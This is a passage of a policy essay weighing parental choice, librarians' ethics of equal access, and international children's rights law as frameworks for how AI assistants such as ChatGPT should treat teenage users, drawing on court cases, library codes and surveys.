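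Thomas, in a dissent that no other justice joined, relied on the history of the American family. He cited the authority of Puritan fathers, Thomas Jefferson's demand that his daughter report which books she read, and an 1831 manual advising that children, especially those between 12 and 16, read nothing without their mother's approval. He concluded that the people who adopted the First Amendment would not have understood it to include a right to speak to children without going through their parents. California's law let parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles buy the games for a child, so he thought it mostly affected sellers who bypassed the family.

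Scalia, writing for five justices, accepted that parents have traditionally controlled what their children hear, and that the state could perhaps enforce a parent's prohibition. For example, it might require a concert promoter to turn away teenagers whose parents had told the promoter that their children were forbidden to attend. But he denied that the state could therefore require consent in advance. On that theory, he argued, a legislature could make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally or a church without a parent's permission. Such laws, he wrote, "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto".

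Thomas called this reasoning circular because Scalia assumed that the laws in his examples were unconstitutional. Thomas thought the test was how the public understood free speech when it adopted the amendment. Scalia answered that Thomas had found no precedent or compelling reason for such control over children's speech and religion.

I think Scalia made the stronger argument. Thomas shows convincingly that parents had great power at home, but most of the old laws he cites concern labour, marriage and military service. The closest is a colonial Massachusetts rule against entertaining other people's children without consent, which is quite different from a rule about books or ideas.

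The distinction matters for AI because two laws that both seem to support parents can work differently. If a state forbids companies to let minors use an assistant until a parent consents, a 16-year-old whose parents never answer the email is shut out, although nobody in her family decided that she should be, as in Scalia's example of the political rally. If a state instead requires companies to obey parents who have restricted a child's account, nothing changes until a parent acts, as in his concert example. Ambrose's device mark resembles the second law. Scalia endorsed that kind of law only with a "perhaps", so it could still be challenged, but it is much easier to defend as help for parents.

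The Court also doubted that California's ban helped parents much. Some parents had no objection to the games, and for their children the law promoted only "what the State thinks parents ought to want". Parents who did object could already rely on the industry's voluntary age ratings, which left what Scalia called a modest gap in their control. AI companies therefore have a legal interest in making their parental controls work. The better those controls work, including at delivering alerts, the harder it will be for a legislature to show that parents need its help.

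### Mahmoud v. Taylor

The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened parents' rights inside public schools in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons, five of them for children between about 5 and 11. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince whose parents are looking for a bride for him falls in love with a knight and marries him. At first, the board notified parents before teachers used the books and let children opt out. In March 2023 it ended both practices, saying that the number of opt-out requests was disrupting classes and that children who stayed might feel stigmatised when others left.

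Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. The Court ruled six to three that they were likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order requiring the board to tell these parents in advance when it would use the books and to excuse their children while the case continued. Justice Samuel Alito relied on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. He reasoned that the storybooks presented a moral view to young children who trust their teachers, and that the board had told teachers to reinforce it. One guidance document suggested that teachers answer "That comment is hurtful" if a pupil said that a character born a girl can't be a boy. Alito was not persuaded by the board's concern about disruption, because it still let pupils opt out of other lessons, including sex education.

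The decision lets parents withdraw their own children from a lesson without letting them take a book away from other people's children, which makes it attractive as a model of parental choice. But it rests on religious exercise, so parents with purely secular objections can't rely on it directly. It also doesn't help parents who want the school to tell their children more.

If a district supplied an AI assistant to its primary schools, parents could plausibly ask for a similar opt-out. Giving them notice would be harder than for a scheduled reading of *Prince & Knight*, because nobody knows when a seven-year-old will ask an assistant whether two men can marry. The district might have to let families opt out of the whole tool, or configure it to refer such questions to parents. The argument is weaker for teenagers who raise a subject themselves, because the Court was concerned with compulsory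 lessons for young children.

### What parents can change in ChatGPT

A private company can offer parents far more choice than any court requires. In ChatGPT, a parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can have only one linked adult. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings, which the teenager can see but not change while the accounts are linked.

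| Setting | Default | What a parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Turn off this one safeguard, though other teen protections remain |
| Quiet hours | Off | Block ChatGPT completely at chosen times |
| Saved memories | On in most places | Stop ChatGPT using stored details to personalise replies |
| Health | On where available | Disconnect health data, but not block general health questions |
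| Use of chats to improve models | On | Opt the teenager out |
| Voice and image generation | On | Remove either feature |

Most of these settings control when and how a teenager uses ChatGPT and give parents little say over its answers. Neither couple with a 15-year-old daughter could set a rule for questions about contraception. The strict parents could block ChatGPT overnight but couldn't make it tell their daughter to ask them. The permissive parents could turn off the sensitive-content setting but couldn't give their daughter the adult version. Supporters of parental choice should find this disappointing, since OpenAI lets parents add several limits but remove only one.

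Quiet hours and memory settings address the worries about companionship most directly. A parent who blocks ChatGPT after eleven at night prevents long conversations at two in the morning, but also removes one place the teenager might get a crisis hotline number. Turning off memory should make ChatGPT less like a confidant who knows the teenager's history, but the teenager then has to explain a medical condition or learning difficulty again in each conversation.

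### Alerts to parents

Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes teenagers as having "their own privacy rights", and the company shares information with parents only in limited cases. There are now three:

- a serious concern about self-harm;
- behaviour that may point to disordered eating;
- the closure of the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

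When software flags a conversation for possible self-harm, a small team of trained people at OpenAI reviews it. If they see signs of acute distress, the parent gets an email, text message or phone notification. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) accepts that there will sometimes be false alarms and argues that this is better than staying silent. The alert describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation, even though OpenAI's reviewers may read what the child wrote about wanting to die.

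The violence alert began in July 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes an example in which the parent first hears of an "important update" and has to click through to learn that OpenAI has closed the account. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI is also preparing alerts for accounts it pauses because a teenager repeatedly discusses violence.

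The Youth AI Safety Institute's failed alert tests matter more for parental choice than for stricter defaults, because parents can't act on a warning they never receive. The institute got alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It inferred that the system responds more to a teenager's history than to the severity of a single message. If so, parents will hear about a long decline but may miss a sudden crisis, when a quick warning would be most useful.

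### How many parents use controls

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many parents link accounts, so the best evidence comes from other products. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit with technology companies among its members, had the polling firm Ipsos survey more than 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia. *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* (FOSI, 2026) reports that 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the device, while 68% had at least one household rule about using it. Among parents and children who used a given control, 81% to 86% said it worked, depending on the control.

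Linking accounts takes more effort than setting up a phone, and far fewer families seem to do it. Evan Spiegel, who runs the messaging app Snapchat, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. That was about 2% of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the US. ChatGPT may do better because news of the lawsuits has alarmed parents, but its rate would have to be about 25 times as high to reach half of families.

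Some parents don't know their children use AI, so they don't know there is anything to control. In the FOSI survey, 38% of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had. A YouGov survey in France found a similar gap among younger children. According to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026), 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general AI tools such as ChatGPT every week, and 26% of their parents realised it. These children are below ChatGPT's minimum age of 13, so they shouldn't have an account for a parent to link.

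Supporters can reply that the right to decide includes the right to leave the settings alone, and that talking with a child may do more than changing a setting. That is fair for parents who know what their child uses and are content with it. But the surveys suggest that many parents have made no decision at all, so the company's default applies to their children. We therefore still need to decide what the default should be, although parental choice can make a bad default less harmful for families who pay attention.

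### Teenagers who are unsafe at home

FOSI also found that nine in ten children feel able to talk to their parents if something online makes them feel unsafe. For those families, an alert probably brings help. The remaining tenth includes some teenagers who turn to an AI assistant because they aren't safe at home. A boy whose father would throw him out for being gay has good reason to hide his questions, and an alert that he may be suicidal could start the conversation he most fears having with his father.

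The linking rules give the teenager some protection. He has to accept the invitation, he can end the link at any time, and his father never sees a transcript. But OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks, and a father who controls the phone can insist on the link.

American law has dealt with a similar problem. In his dissent in *Brown*, Thomas quoted *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979) in praise of parental authority. The *Bellotti* opinion also concluded that a state requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion must let her go to a judge instead. The constitutional right behind that ruling no longer exists, but many states have kept the procedure. It leaves the parental consent rule in place for most families and gives an endangered teenager another adult to turn to.

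OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets an adult user choose one person whom the company may notify about a serious suicide concern. Teenagers can't use it, and their alerts go to the linked parent or guardian. If a teenager could name an aunt or a school counsellor, either alongside the parent or in the parent's place, fewer would have to choose between an alert that puts them in danger and no alert at all. Parents who believe they have a right to know would object to being replaced. I think the teenager's safety should come first in cases of self-harm, because the alert is meant to get the child help.

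### Whether alerts deter questions

Even teenagers with kind parents may ask an AI assistant less if they think a parent could find out what they asked. Many have something private to ask. Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 1,950 people aged 10 to 17 and found that 54% used AI for personal or social reasons (Leaver, 2026, *Who's Raising Our Children*). Of those who did, a third had sought advice about physical health and a fifth about mental health.

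No study seems to have measured how parental alerts change what teenagers ask an assistant, but research on clinics gives reason to worry. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) asked 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescription contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. Hardly any said they would stop having sex. Librarians keep minors' questions confidential partly because they worry that minors would otherwise not ask.

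The girls were predicting what they would do, and some might have acted differently. The clinic would also have notified parents about contraception, whereas OpenAI's alerts cover self-harm, eating disorders and violence, so a question about the morning-after pill should not trigger one. But a 15-year-old decides what to type based on what she believes her parents will learn, and she may not know which topics trigger an alert. If she does know and has suicidal thoughts, she has a reason to keep quiet or to open an unlinked account.

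OpenAI could send fewer alerts to reassure teenagers, but then it would miss more emergencies. It can reduce needless fear with less risk by explaining the system when a teenager accepts the link. It needs only one screen to list the three triggers and explain that parents never see the conversation.

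## The case for equal access: the professional ethics of librarians

Librarians and supporters of parental choice agree that parents may limit what their own child reads, but they disagree about what access the child should have by default. In a library that follows the profession's rules, a 15-year-old has the same access as an adult until her parents decide otherwise, and staff don't tell her parents what she asked for.

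### The American Library Association's rules

The *Library Bill of Rights* (1939) is a policy of the American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body for US librarians, and courts do not enforce it. Article V tells libraries not to deny or limit anyone's use of them because of "origin, age, background, or views". The ALA added age to that list in 1967, after a conference on teenagers and intellectual freedom, which is librarians' term for the right to seek and receive information from all points of view without restriction. The ALA reaffirmed the inclusion of age in 1996. Article VII, on privacy and confidentiality, also covers people of every age. The ALA added that article in 2019, according to EBSCO's reference article *Library Bill of Rights* (2024).

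The ALA explains what Article V means for children in *Access to Library Resources and Services for Minors*, which it adopted in 1972 and last rewrote in May 2025. A library violates the article if it restricts people because of their age, apparent maturity, schooling, literacy or legal status. It shouldn't set a minimum age for a library card, lend minors fewer books than adults, or demand a parent's permission from anyone old enough to visit alone. Staff shouldn't comment on whether a book suits a young borrower. A library may make exceptions for safety or cost, such as keeping children out of some rooms or declining to lend them expensive equipment.

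The ALA's position on labels is less absolute. *Labeling and Rating Systems* accepts labels that help people find things, such as a coloured dot on reference books, and rejects labels that warn readers off. A "young adult" label on a spine helps a teenager find novels, but it becomes a barrier if staff use it to turn away a 12-year-old. A library catalogue may show a film's PG-13 rating if it names the source, but the library shouldn't enforce the rating. Meta took PG-13 as its guide to what its AI tells teenagers, which is the kind of enforcement the ALA asks libraries to avoid.

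The American Library Association "cannot recommend" internet filters, according to its *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*. It recognises that many libraries depend on government money for their computers and may have to filter. It asks those libraries to let people request access to a blocked page with little delay and without losing their privacy.

Under the ALA's Code of Ethics, also from 1939, individual librarians should give accurate, unbiased and courteous answers to every request, keep people's research confidential, and separate private convictions from professional duties. The code makes no exception for young people. But it has limited practical force. Luo (2016) cites researchers who consider it mainly aspirational and found that 57% of library managers were at best somewhat familiar with it. Many public libraries still require a parent's signature for a child's card.

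The ALA's policies lead to these results when applied to the seven ways of answering a minor differently. The results for tone and referrals are inferences, because the ALA has no specific rule on either.

| What the assistant does | Closest library practice | Result under ALA policy |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes minors | Setting a minimum age for a card | Violation |
| Refuses | Declining to lend a book because the borrower is young | Violation |
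| Omits detail | Cutting pages out of a book | Censorship |
| Changes tone | Explaining the catalogue in simpler words | Probably acceptable |
| Adds a referral | Mentioning a clinic while handing over the book | Probably acceptable |
| Declines role play | None | No rule |
| Alerts a parent | Telling a parent what a child looked up | Breach of confidentiality |

### Why librarians reject age as a test

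Children of the same age need different things. One 12-year-old may want a book about breast cancer for a school project, and another because her mother has just found a lump. A rule based on age treats them alike and may fail the second girl when she most needs help. The librarian can't easily tell them apart either. Bunge's *Ethics and the Reference Librarian* quotes Samuel Rothstein's observation that librarians serve anonymous people "whose needs and capabilities they cannot really know".

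The ALA leaves restrictions to parents because they know more about their own children. Its *Minors and Online Activity* asks libraries to make clear that a parent decides for "their child—and only their child". A librarian who refuses a book to every 15-year-old overrules any parents who wanted their child to have it. The ALA says that libraries can't act *in loco parentis*, the legal term for taking over a parent's role.

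The ALA's examples of libraries overstepping include computer systems that block material "without parental permission", which seems to allow restrictions that a parent has chosen. But the ALA also opposes requiring a parent's permission for access when a child is old enough to visit alone. This resembles Scalia's distinction between enforcing a parent's prohibition and requiring consent in advance. A teen mode would fit the ALA's rules if a parent switched it on, but not if it started automatically.

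Librarians also worry about what people do without information. Dorothy Broderick, whom Bunge quotes, trusted that most people with access to all points of view would choose what was least destructive for themselves and society. She worried "far more about decisions based on ignorance". The 15-year-old who doesn't know about the 72-hour limit is a good example of what worried her. Her confidence is harder to share when a nine-year-old finds instructions for a dangerous stunt.

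The American Library Association's (ALA) position protects minors much better from restrictions imposed by librarians than from those imposed by parents. If a girl's parents forbid books about contraception, the ALA affirms their right to guide her and offers her little except confidentiality.

### The reference interview

People often ask librarians for something other than what they need. A man who asks where the medical books are may want to know whether a mole is dangerous. Librarians therefore begin with a short conversation called the reference interview. Guidelines from the Reference and User Services Association, a division of the ALA, long divided it into five steps:

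1. Be approachable. The librarian looks up, greets the person and seems willing to be interrupted.
2. Show interest. The librarian pays attention and doesn't react with shock or amusement.
3. Listen and ask. The librarian lets the person finish, asks open questions and restates the request to check it.
4. Search. The librarian looks for sources and explains the search along the way.
5. Follow up. The librarian asks whether the answer is complete and suggests another place to look if it isn't.

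The third step is the delicate one, because "Why do you want to know?" sounds like a demand for a good reason. In 1986 Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney recommended neutral questioning instead. The librarian asks what the person is trying to understand or do and what help would be useful, and lets them decide how much to reveal. The children's librarian Ashley Brown describes asking a question at the library as "an act of courage and vulnerability", which is a good reason not to make a child justify it.

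Suppose a 14-year-old boy types "can you die from not eating?" OpenAI counts disordered eating among its higher-risk areas, so a cautious teen mode might go straight to a warning. An assistant that followed librarians' reference interview would answer yes, then ask what he wants to know about it. If he is writing about the Irish famine, it can explain what starvation does to the body and suggest sources. If he replies that he hasn't eaten since Tuesday, which the assistant could not have learned from an age estimate, it should turn to his safety.

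When time matters, the information has to come before any questions. A girl who asks about emergency contraception needs the deadline for taking it in the first reply, because she may not come back for a second.

Bunge considers three models of professional work as a possible ethical basis for this conversation. Under a paternalist model, the librarian decides what is good for the person. Under a contract model, the two deal as equals, although the librarian knows far more about sources. Bunge prefers a fiduciary model, in which the librarian has special duties because they know more and the person must trust them. The librarian judges which sources are good, and the person decides what to value and what to do with the information.

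The fiduciary model fits assistants well, and it includes a duty of candour that few of them meet. Bunge regards a librarian who withholds information that would help someone direct their own search as paternalistic. An assistant that leaves out a fact because the user is 15 should therefore at least tell her so and say where she could ask. The model also allows more adjustment for age than the ALA does, because Bunge expects the librarian to take on more responsibility when someone is less able to decide, which could mean choosing the source for a confused ten-year-old.

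### Hauptman's bomb and Dowd's cocaine

*Information Ethics, A Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) describes a 1976 experiment in which Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested how far librarians would take neutrality. At each of six public and seven academic libraries, he tried to look like a man of questionable character and made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian. He asked for information on building a small explosive, then asked whether it could blow up a suburban house.

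None of the 13 librarians refused on ethical grounds. Hauptman concluded that they had put their role as suppliers of information ahead of their responsibility to society. Many librarians resented the conclusion. In his column *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, Holt (2003), then president of North Carolina's library association, mocked Hauptman for being shocked and described the help Hauptman received as "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective)".

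Robert Dowd repeated the test in 1989, asking how to freebase cocaine, or turn it into a smokable form. According to *LIBS 674 Ethics Assignment* (Toure, 2023), a paper for a library course, he sampled 13 academic and public libraries, as Hauptman had. Later writers usually treat his results as support for Hauptman's finding that librarians don't refuse such questions on moral grounds. Dowd's question is closer to the worry about minors because the person asking was the one most likely to be hurt.

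Both samples were tiny, and both men were adults, so neither experiment shows what librarians do when a child asks. It is also hard to tell a moral objection from bad service. Južnič, Urbanija and colleagues (2001), in *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide*, tested Slovenian public libraries with requests about suicide, necrophilia and pictures of corpses. They concluded that the problem was the quality of the service more than ethical difficulty. Similarly, when an AI assistant gives a teenager a poor answer about drugs, an outsider may not know whether the company restricted the subject or the model answered badly.

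In her paper, Toure responds to a version of Hauptman's problem in which teenagers want instructions for a car bomb. She would neither call the police nor ask about their motives. Her answer applies the confidentiality rule accurately and would probably alarm most parents.

Bunge thinks Hauptman was wrong to blame the librarians for putting professional ethics above personal ethics. A librarian who disapproves of birth control still has to help someone find out about it. But he accepts that the duty to the person asking has limits, because librarians also have duties to people who could get hurt. He argues that "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" of an illegal or injurious purpose is enough to justify a refusal, but a vague suspicion is not. Hauptman had also come to base his case on preventing injury to others, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about how sure a librarian must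 be. A suspicious stranger who asks about blowing up a house is a hard case for Bunge.

Neither man's argument depends on the age of the person asking. An assistant that followed Bunge's standard would look for signs of a dangerous purpose in what the user had written, and would respond to those signs in the same way whether the user was 15 or 45. It would often have more evidence than a librarian, because people tell chatbots a great deal over an hour, while a librarian may have only two minutes with someone at a desk.

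The librarians' position looks weakest on suicide. Bunge treats the wish to protect people from information about suicide as paternalism, and he quotes John Swan's remark that "reading about suicide is not the same as committing it". That is true, but it leaves out the evidence that delay can save lives. Librarians have long recognized this difficulty. In 1983 the magazine *American Libraries* asked its readers whether it was ethical to help a student find a suicide manual, and added, "is that all you do?"

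TH Köln's *Edili*, a German university's collection of ethical problems for librarians, includes a case in which a clinic director asks a nearby public library to remove two books on suicide. One possible solution is to keep the books but take them off the open shelves, so readers have to request them. The commentary calls this "a mild form of censorship". On the evidence about delay, it might also be the best option, since a researcher loses only a few minutes. The public favoured much tighter restrictions than librarians did in an undated University of Illinois survey of 1,181 people, summarised by suicideinfo.ca. It found that 71% of the public wanted no such books in the library and only 10% would have made them available to anyone, compared with 66% of the librarians sampled.

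### Selecting books and composing answers

Librarians select books by age all the time. They buy picture books for four-year-olds and shelve them in a children's room, away from the medical textbooks. The ALA asks for "developmentally appropriate collections", but also tells librarians not to decide what is appropriate for each person. The two instructions are compatible if librarians may consider age when they build a collection for thousands of children, but may not consider it when one child asks for a particular book.

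Lester Asheim's 1953 essay "Not Censorship but Selection" is the classic account of the difference between the two. It argues that a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, whereas a censor looks for reasons to reject it. The obvious weakness of this distinction is that it depends on motive. A book is equally absent from the shelf whether a librarian rejected it for its dull prose or for its gay characters, and librarians have an interest in calling their own choices selection. Judges have faced the same problem in cases about removed library books.

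Librarians can partly defend leaving books out, because no library can afford every book. An assistant has no shelf space to run out of, but it still has to be selective because its answers must be short enough to read. The 72-hour limit takes up only half a sentence, though, so if an assistant gives it to adults and not to teenagers, lack of room can't be the reason.

A children's room makes suitable books easy to find, but a child can also walk out and use the adult shelves. A teenager can't leave ChatGPT's teen mode in the same way, because she can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. An assistant would work more like a children's room if it gave younger users a short, plain answer first, then the full one to anyone who asked.

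The comparison with libraries is less helpful once an assistant gives advice. A librarian hands over a book that someone else wrote and a publisher checked. Bunge tells librarians not to offer medical or legal advice, and to help people find information without interpreting it for them. An assistant writes the explanation, applies it to the user's situation and may recommend what to do next, which makes it more like a pharmacist. A good pharmacist adjusts her advice for a young customer. Library ethics is therefore a sound guide to whether a 15-year-old girl should get the facts about a pill, but not to how an assistant should counsel her about her boyfriend.

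A librarian can also see who is asking. She can notice that a boy is about six, or that a teenager has been crying, and be gentler without refusing anything. An assistant has only the user's words and perhaps a guess at their age. It should be slower to assume that everything is fine, but it also has less justification for withholding an answer because of that guess.

### Confidentiality

The ALA's policy on minors includes a right to use the library "without being watched or monitored". Bunge gives a practical reason for such confidentiality. If librarians reported pupils to teachers for suspected plagiarism, pupils would stop asking for help and might avoid libraries altogether. The girls at Wisconsin's family-planning clinics said they would react in much the same way if the clinics told their parents.

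Librarians sometimes break confidence. Luo surveyed 212 US reference librarians, four-fifths of them in academic libraries, about ethical problems at work. One described a caller who said he was going to kill himself, and the library's director eventually approved a call to the police. That library never tells officers whether a person in a photograph has been in the building, and the respondent worried that this had helped criminals and runaway children. Bunge would allow disclosure, after careful thought, when serious harm is highly likely or a competent legal authority requires it.

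An alert about a suicidal teenager could meet that standard, but OpenAI's alert about behaviour that *may* point to disordered eating probably could not. The library in Luo's survey also called emergency responders, while OpenAI's alerts go first to a parent, who may be part of the problem.

A bigger difference is what each institution keeps. Bunge recommends that libraries limit how long they store search records and who can see them. The ALA wants libraries to support privacy policies that stop companies from collecting and using minors' online activity for profit. OpenAI stores conversations, scans them for danger and by default uses teenagers' chats to improve its models. A company can't offer a librarian's confidentiality while it does this, even if it never contacts a parent.

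### Library policy on AI and minors

The American Library Association (ALA) revised its main policies on minors in May and June 2025, when most American teenagers had already tried a chatbot. Neither policy mentions AI, but both are broad enough to cover it. The ALA maintains that minors have a right to receive information through "online applications" and "technologies", and that online safety concerns "should not justify limiting access for minors". *ALA Policy Manual Section B* (2026) still includes the association's policies on filtering and on minors' online activity. There is little sign of dissent in the ALA's governing Council, which approved 11 revised interpretations together in 2025 by 130 votes to 1, according to American Libraries' *Council II*.

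If a public library offered an AI assistant on its own computers, these policies would count against an automatic teen mode. They would support teaching young users how to check an answer, since the American Library Association (ALA) wants librarians to teach online skills at a level suited to a child's maturity. An earlier dispute with Hoopla, a service that lends e-books and films through libraries, gives some idea of how the ALA treats technology companies. When Hoopla adopted age and content ratings, the ALA objected that there were better ways to answer people's concerns than filters and ratings. The ALA has no authority over Hoopla or OpenAI, but libraries are Hoopla's customers and can press it for changes, whereas few of ChatGPT's teenage users reach it through a library.

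### Dissent among librarians

Outside the Council, some librarians think the ALA goes too far. *The Culture War, the Library Bill of Rights and the Protection of Minors*, a 2024 essay, collects their arguments and lists states where government bodies or library associations have broken with the ALA, including Texas, Florida and Montana. The legal scholar Shirley Wiegand argued in 1996 that a claim to full adult rights for minors "would fail in a court of law". She was right that courts let states keep some sexual material from minors. The ALA partly concedes the point in its policy on filters, which says minors have First Amendment rights "to a lesser degree" than adults. But a professional body can ask its members to do more than the law requires, so Wiegand's objection doesn't show that equal access is a bad policy.

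In 2000, Martin Frick, Kay Mathiesen and Don Fallis made a moral objection to equal access. They wrote that no sensible parent wants a child to stick a fork in a light socket, so an adult who stops the child is helping the parent. They thought a librarian who keeps a child away from hard-core pornography helps the parent in the same way. The argument is persuasive where nearly all parents agree, but it doesn't work for information about contraception, on which parents disagree.

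The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), the profession's global body, takes a position between the ALA and its critics. Its code of ethics asks librarians to secure access to information for all and reject censorship, but also to "respect the protection of minors" without reducing adults' rights. IFLA doesn't define protection, so the clause could justify a separate shelf in one country and a locked cabinet in another. Some librarians want stronger protection. Anoh argues in *Ivorian Librarians Faced with the Protection of Minors* that librarians' codes should protect young people as codes in other professions, such as audiovisual media, do. The ALA's rule makes most sense where people see raising children as the parents' responsibility. Librarians have more reason to intervene where the whole community shares that responsibility.

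The essay also quotes a 2008 handbook edited by Kenneth Himma and Herman Tavani, which questions whether the usual arguments for intellectual freedom apply to children at all. Those arguments assume a person who can weigh information and choose, which young children can't yet do well. The handbook opposes having librarians decide on the spot what each child may read. It suggests that society could draw lines based on normal cognitive development or the age at which children take on adult responsibilities. It also cites a strong defender of children's rights who thought intellectual freedom meant little before about age seven, an age that a 15-year-old is well past.

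## The case for limits that loosen as children grow: international children's rights law

The 2008 handbook suggested setting limits according to children's development, which is already a principle of international law. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives people under 18 their own rights, which they exercise with less adult help as they grow. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. Anyone who limits what an assistant tells a minor therefore has to justify the limit, whether the minor is 13 or 17.

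### A treaty that supports both sides

The Convention ranks neither protection nor information above the other. Seven of its articles bear on what an assistant may withhold from the 15-year-old who asks about emergency contraception.

| Article | What states must do | How it bears on her question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make children's best interests a primary consideration | Both sides can rely on it |
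| 5 | Respect parents' guidance, given in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities | Her parents may advise her, but with a lighter hand than when she was eight |
| 12 | Hear children's views and give them weight according to age and maturity | Teenagers should have a say in the rule |
| 13 | Protect the freedom to seek and receive information, with limited exceptions | Supports a full answer |
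| 16 | Prevent arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy | Counts against routine alerts to parents and intrusive age checks |
| 17 | Ensure access to diverse sources, and encourage guidelines against injurious material | Supports health information, but also some limits |
| 19 | Protect children from violence, abuse and neglect by those who care for them | Supports a referral if someone is abusing her |

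Article 17 supports stricter defaults better than Article 19 does. Article 19 concerns harm to a child in the care of a parent, guardian or other carer, and a chatbot is not obviously any of these. Under Article 17, states are to encourage guidelines that protect children from harmful material, although those guidelines must take account of the right to information in Article 13.

The phrase "evolving capacities" comes from Article 5, which describes parents as giving direction and guidance "in the exercise by the child of the rights" in the Convention. The child therefore holds the rights, and her parents help her use them. In *Pierce*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court protected a liberty that belonged to the parents. The principle of evolving capacities also departs from the American Library Association's rule that age is no reason to restrict access, since a six-year-old needs much more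 guidance than a 16-year-old.

### Gillick and the decision at hand

In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), four years before the UN adopted the Convention, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether a child's maturity could matter more than her age. Government guidance allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to give contraceptive advice and treatment to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. The Lords ruled against her by three to two.

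Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide on medical treatment ends when a child has enough intelligence and maturity to "understand fully what is proposed". For contraception, he thought this included understanding the moral and family questions as well as the medical ones. Lord Fraser held that a doctor could give a girl contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' consent if she understood the advice, refused to involve her parents, and was likely to have sex with or without contraception. Her health also had to be likely to suffer without this help, and her best interests had to require the doctor to give it without their consent.

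A child can be ready for one decision but not another. Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd to claim that a 15-year-old couldn't agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Templeman, who dissented, accepted that an intelligent 15-year-old could consent to having her tonsils out, but not to contraception. The judges on both sides therefore considered the particular decision, and they disagreed about how hard the decision about contraception was.

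An English doctor may prescribe the pill to a mature 15-year-old without asking her parents, so it is difficult to see why an assistant should keep the 72-hour limit from her. Knowing the limit does not commit her to anything, and she would need to understand it to show a doctor that she was competent.

Gillick is harder to apply when an assistant gives advice. A doctor can watch the girl's reactions, ask about an older boyfriend and see her again, and is personally accountable for the judgement. An assistant can ask her to explain the choice in her own words, but it can't tell whether someone else is typing. It would be sensible for an assistant to give the basic facts without testing her maturity, and to look for signs of understanding or pressure before giving personal advice.

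### Applying Article 13(2) to a single teen mode

Article 13(2) allows a state to restrict a child's access to information only if the restriction is "provided by law" and necessary for one of a few listed aims. The *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026), issued by free-expression monitors from the UN and from regional bodies for Europe (OSCE), the Americas (OAS) and Africa (ACHPR), describes this as a three-part test of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality.

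Suppose a country that has ratified the Convention orders every AI company to run one teen mode that treats ages 13 to 17 alike, as ChatGPT for Teens does in practice.

1. **Legality.** The law has to be public, and clear enough for people to know what it restricts. A ban on instructions for self-harm could meet that standard. An order to withhold "unsuitable" answers probably couldn't, especially if each company's classifier decided what was unsuitable and the company could change it overnight.

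2. **Legitimate aim.** The permitted aims are the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. The child's own welfare is not on the list, which is surprising in a treaty about children. A government would have to rely on public health, probably with support from Articles 3 and 17. Morals would be a riskier basis. Russia defended its ban on "propaganda" about gay relationships partly as protection for minors, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected that defence in *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), under a separate treaty.

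3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction has to work, a milder one must not be able to do the job, and the benefit has to justify what children lose. Here the government would have to defend the rule for the 17-year-old as well as for the 13-year-old.

Some restrictions pass the third step at both 13 and 17. A 17-year-old loses almost no information when an assistant declines sexual role play. The evidence that delay prevents suicides also applies beyond age 16, so a ban on describing suicide methods is justified throughout the teens, and probably for adults. Withholding the time limit for emergency contraception fails at both ages, because pregnancy would harm a 13-year-old at least as much as a 17-year-old.

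Age matters most for frank advice about sex, alcohol or dieting. In England a 17-year-old can lawfully have sex, but anyone who has sex with a 13-year-old commits a crime. If lawmakers write a single rule for both ages with 13-year-olds in mind, 17-year-olds lose advice about something they may lawfully do. The evidence on how early reasoning matures also makes it harder to justify giving 17-year-olds the same answers as 13-year-olds.

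The government's best reply would be that two modes require companies to know more about each user. That is a real drawback, but it justifies a single mode for everyone under 18 only if that mode is limited to restrictions the government can defend for a 17-year-old.

### General Comment 25

The Convention predates the web, so the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the group of experts that monitors it, has published its interpretation of how the treaty applies online. General comments of this kind carry weight with courts and governments but do not bind them. *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* draws on consultations with 709 children in 28 countries.

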